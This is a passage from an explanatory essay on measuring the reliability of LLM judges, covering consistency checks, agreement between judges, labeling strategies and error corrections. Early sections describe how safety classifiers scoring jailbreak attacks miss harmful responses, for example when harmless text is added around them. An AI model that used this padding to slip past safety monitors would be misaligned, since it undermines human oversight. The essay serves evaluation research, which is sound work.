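Maple and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. Each grade depends mainly on the ratio of a model's harmful response rate to a reference model's. The judge's errors don't cancel in this ratio, even if its error rates are the same for both models. If it flags 85% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, a reference model with a true rate of 2% is measured at 11.5%, and a model with a true rate of 10% is measured at 17.5%. This reduces the ratio from 5 to about 1.5.

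Subtracting the rate without an attack from the rate under attack cancels out the judge's false alarms only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both conditions. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to understand the responses. Suppose an attack raises the true rate of harmful responses from 10% to 12%, but makes the responses harder to read, so the share of harmful responses that the judge catches falls from 90% to 60%. With no false alarms, the reported rate falls from 9% to 7.2%.

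Adding text to 100 responses lowered the share that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful from 55% to 42%, although the number that were actually harmful did not change. A model that habitually surrounds its answers with harmless text could look safer for the same reason.

Misses can also hide successful attacks when a benchmark uses a cutoff. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested leading models. It defines a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

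Suppose a judge missed 20% of successful attempts for every jailbreak and raised no false alarms. A jailbreak would then need a true success rate of about 94% to pass this mark. The benchmark found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but with such a judge, that result wouldn't rule out a jailbreak that works 80% of the time. The judge would still have flagged about 64% of that jailbreak's attempts as successful.

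## What can be learned with few labels or none

Labels revealed most of the errors described so far, but testers often have few or none. Labels can be expensive or disputed, and for some questions nobody knows the right answer yet. A tester can still find errors by measuring consistency, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Sage, a benchmark that requires 19,500 verdicts from each judge. They estimate that a cheap model can produce these in under an hour for less than $7, while people would need 100 days and about $82,000. They also had 20 graduate students compare answers to some of the questions, with one student seeing a pair in one order and another seeing it in reverse. On the harder set of answers, the two students' verdicts conflicted on 33% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro,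 the most consistent of the 13 models they tested, contradicted itself on 25%.

This comparison is unfair to the students, because it compares one student's verdict with another's, but the model's verdict with its own. A majority vote of several annotators would also be more reliable than one student's verdict. Still, if two educated people often disagree about a pair, a judge's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

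### Checking relations between outputs

Software engineers had the same problem decades earlier. Testing usually assumes a "test oracle", a way to decide whether a program's output is correct, but many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between several outputs of the same program. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. In a large network, the answer is hard to check. But the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so if the program returns two different distances, it has a bug.

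A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a system's output should change, or stay the same, when its input is changed in a particular way. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for language models: replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change whether a model classes a sentence as positive or negative. Swapping the order of two answers is a metamorphic test of a judge.

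A relation catches only the bugs that break it. A program that doubled every distance would pass the swap test, because both distances would be wrong by the same factor. It would also pass another test that Chen and colleagues describe, which splits the route at an intermediate point and checks that the two parts add up to the whole. It would fail another of their tests, which uses the program to compute the distance from the second point on the route to the second-to-last, adds the lengths of the first and last links, and checks that the sum equals the original answer. The link lengths come from the network, not the program, so they would not be doubled. In the same way, a few labels can reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time.

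In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models whose answers people can't check. They looked for inputs whose correct answers must satisfy some rule, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the tester doesn't know which.

Tests of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, found errors without using labels. The engine rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning, yet it changed the engine's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. No human expert could have reliably labeled these positions, but each large difference proves that at least one of the two ratings is wrong.

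They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to make bail decisions, and it was sometimes more likely to grant bail when a suspect had committed more crimes. Labels are hard to get here for a different reason, which is that if a court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended.

Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss other errors. That is a sensible choice when the goal is to find bugs rather than estimate accuracy.

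Forecasting can test whether consistency predicts accuracy, because the outcomes of events eventually provide labels. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found a strong correlation between the two across forecasters, although some checks predicted accuracy better than others. The study therefore proposes using consistency to compare forecasters on distant events that can't be scored yet.

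### Ranking judges with Sage

Sage contains 650 questions, taken from RewardBench 2 and from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which form 15 pairs. The judge compares every pair in both orders and can declare a tie.

Feng and colleagues compute two measures from these verdicts. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. The weak total order violation score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits its verdicts.

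The answers in Sage-Easy come from six models of very different ability. Those in Sage-Hard all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability was 7% on Sage-Easy and 25% on Sage-Hard.

Sage's second measure, the number of required changes, adds little to its first, the number of conflicting pairs. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so there are at least as many required changes as conflicting pairs. On Sage-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.75 conflicting pairs and 4.08 required changes per question. Across all 13 judges and both sets, conflicting pairs account for at least about 89% of the required changes, so Sage mostly tests consistency under order swaps.

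Both measures give a minimum error rate without labels. Feng and colleagues point out that correct verdicts would fit a ranking, so a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of changes needed to make its verdicts fit one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Sage-Hard, at least 13.6% of verdicts were wrong by this measure, while half the flip rate gives a minimum of 12.5%. The true error rate could be much higher.

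Feng and colleagues checked whether the measures also track accuracy by comparing them with labeled benchmarks. Across the 13 judges, instability had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on deceptive pairs from LLMBar and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. For the ordering measure, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88. Thirteen judges is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the 0.89 correlation runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.97. But Ok and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found strong correlations on other tests, so the relationship is probably real.

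### From many judges to one

Sage's correlation, like the earlier ones, helps identify which of two very different judges is more accurate, but it doesn't measure how often either is right. The rank correlation would have been the same if every judge in the study had made twice as many errors.

The 13 judges also ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over such a wide range, general ability improves both consistency and accuracy. Other changes can improve consistency without improving accuracy. When Feng and colleagues had judges write a set of criteria for each question and reuse it for every pair, instability fell by 16%. Fixed criteria make a judge more consistent whether or not they are good, so this result doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate.

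In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found judges that were far from the trend. They had six small judges compare pairs of texts in both orders and built a ranking from the verdicts. They used two collections, one of 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and one of 200 student essays with human grades. The table shows three of the judges on the school texts. "Far-apart pairs" are the quarter of pairs whose human ratings differ most.

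| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Consistency, far-apart pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma gave contradictory verdicts on more than three-quarters of the pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. On those pairs, it almost always chose whichever text came first, so its two verdicts cancelled out as a tie. Its consistent verdicts, which were more often on pairs far apart in difficulty, were enough to produce a reasonable ranking. GPT-5.4-mini was barely more consistent than GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking was much better.

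Brocai and Becker explain that judges flip mostly on close pairs, where a wrong verdict does little damage to a ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with consistency on all pairs and 0.90 with consistency on far-apart pairs. With only 12 data points, the 0.56 was not statistically significant, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86. That range includes the 0.80 that Feng and colleagues found on LLMBar, so the two studies don't conflict. The better predictor still requires labels, because the tester needs human ratings to know which pairs are far apart.

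The exception matters only to someone who wants a ranking. If one text in each pair really is easier, Gemma's flip rate of 78% means at least 39% of its individual verdicts were wrong, which makes it too unreliable for deciding single comparisons.

The choice of tests matters as well. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) describe a tool that writes metamorphic tests to suit what a judge is supposed to assess. Some of these tests check the direction in which a score changes. For example, adding a polite insult to a text should not lower its toxicity score. They used the tool to test 11 models that judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, and ranked the models by the share of tests they passed. This ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, compared with only 0.10 when the tests came from the Judge Reliability Harness.

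Some of that difference may be noise, since SANE produced 165 usable tests and the harness produced 55. But a tester without labels would have had two very different rankings and no way to tell which was better.

Consistency is also a clue to whether a particular answer is right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer finance questions, including some from professional exams, under ten kinds of edit. The models were answering rather than judging, but the same reasoning applies. They were wrong in 34% of cases where their answers were inconsistent and 5.8% where they were consistent. Keeping only the consistent answers would therefore have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

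Keeping only the consistent cases would have kept most of the errors. About nine in ten cases were consistent, so they accounted for 60% of all wrong answers despite their low error rate. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. A stricter consistency threshold removed few of the consistent errors.

Repeated sampling has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement among a model's own answers correlated with correctness at only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that model's answers largely agreed in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of those.

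### Statistics that describe the test items

Some statistics that need no labels can't separate a judge's errors from the material it judges. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which exam designers use to measure whether the questions in a test go together. Zhu computed it for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science checklists. With *K* checklist points:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the points / variance of the total score)

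KR-20 is zero when whether an answer includes one point has no bearing on whether it includes the others, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the separate variances. KR-20 rises if some answers include most of the points and others include few. The formula does not account for whether the judge is right.

KR-20 barely distinguished the judge's verdicts from error-free ones. It was 0.5223 for the judge, which was wrong on 4.72% of the points, and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. Someone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability and rejected the judge for it would have to reject a perfect judge too. When Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% in simulations and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

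The two values are close partly by luck. Scattered errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the judge's errors were clustered. It often accepted several missing points in the same answer, which made the total scores vary more and raised KR-20 again. A judge's mistakes can therefore raise KR-20 when they cluster.

Zhu recommends checking every statistic by computing it on the labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. The value on the labels is the value a perfect judge would get on the same items. The table does this for three statistics, counting an answer as a pass if it has at least five of the ten points. The dependability index measures how far scores lie from the pass mark relative to their measurement error. The Livingston–Lewis estimate predicts how often an answer's pass or fail result would match its result on a much larger pool of checklist points.

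| Statistic | Needs labels? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | No | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | No | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | No | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of correct pass/fail decisions | Yes | 0.928 | 1 |

Two of the three label-free statistics are higher for the real judge than for a perfect one.

The flip rate does better on this check. A perfect judge never flips when an edit preserves the label, whatever the items are, so any flips come from the judge. The same is true of Sage's measures if the correct verdicts form a ranking. KR-20 uses one set of verdicts from one judge under fixed conditions, while a flip rate measures how often verdicts change when the conditions do. Zhu's objection therefore doesn't count against tests like Sage, though the size of the flip rate still depends on the items. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*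 (2026) found that reliability depended more on the criterion than on the judge. All four judges it tested were reliable on coherence and relevance, but none was reliable on fluency.

### Agreement among judges

A tester without labels can also compare verdicts from several judges. If two judges give opposite verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree.

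*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to detect, without labels, that at least one is less accurate than required. Suppose every judge must be right on at least 90% of items. Two judges that meet this standard can disagree on at most 20% of items, so if two judges disagree on 25%, at least one falls short. The alarm never gives a false warning, but it can't detect errors that the judges share, such as the unanimous wrong verdicts of some safety judges.

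Shared errors also reduce what a tester learns from extra judges. Hossain and colleagues ran five small open models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. When *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is only as precise as the average from a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

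For the ten judges, the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so any number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The study's three leading judges, whose correlation is 0.56, are equivalent to only 1.4.

The effective number of independent judges doesn't measure how accurate a majority vote is. A mixed panel of 11 large and small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs. The three leading judges had a much lower effective number, but their majority was right on 93.3%.

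Whether each vote or each pair counts as an observation matters more for significance tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred the labeled winners. In the category with the largest effect, the preference was significant in 79% of draws if all 1,000 votes counted as separate observations, but only 52% if each pair counted once. Votes on the same pair are not independent, so the sample size should be the number of items, which here are pairs.

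In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. When one model marks the others, it accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong, so it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones.

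A tester can't calculate the correlation between judges' errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest estimating it from a small set of trusted labels. Agreement among judges is hard to interpret without such a set.

Disagreement between two judges can show which labels are most useful for comparing their accuracy. If the judges agree on an item with two possible verdicts, they are both right or both wrong, so the item has no effect on the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 such items. The tester labels only those 100 and finds that the first judge was right on 65 and the second on 35. The first judge is therefore 3 percentage points more accurate on the whole set. Labeling the other 900 would show how accurate each judge is but would not change the difference.

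### Labeling a sample of stable and flipped items

The same approach works for a single judge before and after an edit. Suppose a tester runs a judge on both versions of 1,000 items, and 150 verdicts flip. The tester then labels a random 100 of the 850 items whose verdicts stayed the same and a random 50 of the 150 whose verdicts flipped. One label per item is enough to check both verdicts because the edit doesn't change the correct label.

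| Outcome | Found in the sample | Estimated share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times (*a*) | 88 of 100 stable | 85% × 0.88 = 74.8% |
| Wrong both times (*d*) | 12 of 100 stable | 85% × 0.12 = 10.2% |
| Right, then wrong (*b*) | 30 of 50 flipped | 15% × 0.60 = 9.0% |
| Wrong, then right (*c*) | 20 of 50 flipped | 15% × 0.40 = 6.0% |

With 150 labels, the tester can estimate all four outcomes and therefore every metric built from them. Strict accuracy is 74.8%, clean accuracy is 83.8% and edited accuracy is 80.8%. The flips alone show that the mean error is at least 7.5%, and the estimate from the labels is 17.7%.

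The estimate of stable errors has a standard error of 0.85 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%. The estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the judge is wrong on a substantial number of the 85% of items it judges consistently. Halving the standard error would take 400 labels from stable items. If the judge had been wrong on none of the 100 labeled items, the tester could be fairly confident that stable errors made up less than about 2.5% of all items.

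Sampling the two groups separately mainly makes the estimate of the accuracy drop more precise, because the drop depends only on the flipped items. The estimated drop is 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.1. If the tester had drawn 150 items at random from the whole set, only about 22 would have been flipped, and the standard error would have been 3.2. Clean accuracy has a standard error of about 3.0 under either design. Even with separate sampling, the tester can't be sure that the edit lowered accuracy. Labeling the other 100 flipped items would give the exact drop for this set.

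The estimate by Feng and colleagues implies about $4.20 per human comparison on Sage-Hard, so 150 labels would cost around $630. Their $82,000 figure covers having people repeat every verdict, which isn't necessary to find out how often a judge is wrong.

With so few items, errors in the labels matter more. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, we would expect to count 12 errors in 100 stable verdicts when only 7.8% of them are truly wrong, and stable errors would make up 6.6% of all items instead of 10.2%. A tester may therefore do better to have several people label each item than to label more items once. The labelers should not see the judge's verdicts. The items also have to be picked at random from each group, because a tester who labels only the suspicious ones will overestimate the errors.

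Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend a similar check, labeling a small sample to estimate the share of consistent errors before using a consistency filter in a new field. The labels can be reused for any other label-preserving edit of the same items.

### Correcting for known error rates

Often the aim is to measure something about the models being judged, such as how many of their responses are harmful. Researchers can then use a small labeled sample to correct the judge's totals. The formula that corrects attack success rates for both false alarms and misses is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

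*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used this estimator on 65,704 pairs of items that GPT-5.4 had classed as similar or not. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classed 61 of the 70 similar pairs as similar (87.1%) and wrongly classed 3 of the other 94 as similar (3.2%). If it classed 10% of all pairs as similar, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.032)/(0.871 − 0.032), or 8.1%. The study also varied the two error rates when it computed its confidence intervals, because the rates are estimates from only 164 pairs.

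The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the full set as on the labeled sample, but a robustness test is meant to check whether those rates change. For example, the HarmBench classifier flagged 42% of responses after Eiras and colleagues added harmless text, although 50% were harmful. Correcting the 42% with the classifier's rates on the original responses (88% of harmful ones caught, 22% of harmless ones flagged) gives (0.42 − 0.22)/(0.88 − 0.22), or 30%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. A tester needs labels from the edited inputs to correct results on them.

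Another method, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between labels and verdicts in the labeled sample, without estimating the two error rates. Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 responses. In a random 200 of them, it flags 32% and people flag 25%, so the estimate is 30% minus 7 points, or 23%. The labeled responses have to be a random sample of the ones being measured, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator can use labels from a set with a different share of harmful responses, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

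With very few labels, both methods give unstable results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the true rate together, using both the labeled sample and the much larger unlabeled one, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the simpler methods. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and doing this separately for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

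All these corrections apply to totals. They don't show which verdicts are wrong, so they don't help someone who uses a judge to filter individual responses.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a robustness result if it comes with the following:

- Clean accuracy, edited accuracy and consistency on the same items, or the four outcomes themselves, with the number of labels behind each estimate and a confidence interval.
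- The flip rate when the tester repeats the prompt unchanged, next to the flip rate after the edit.
- The error rate among consistent verdicts, and the share of all errors that are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova propose both, broken down by type of edit.
- How often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, as Zhu recommends, measured separately on clean and edited inputs.
- For any reliability coefficient, its value on the labels and a description of how much the test items vary.
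- For a panel of judges, the correlation between their errors, and significance tests that count items instead of votes.

A tester with no labels can still report the flip rates. They can also report half the flip rate after the edit as a lower bound on the mean error.
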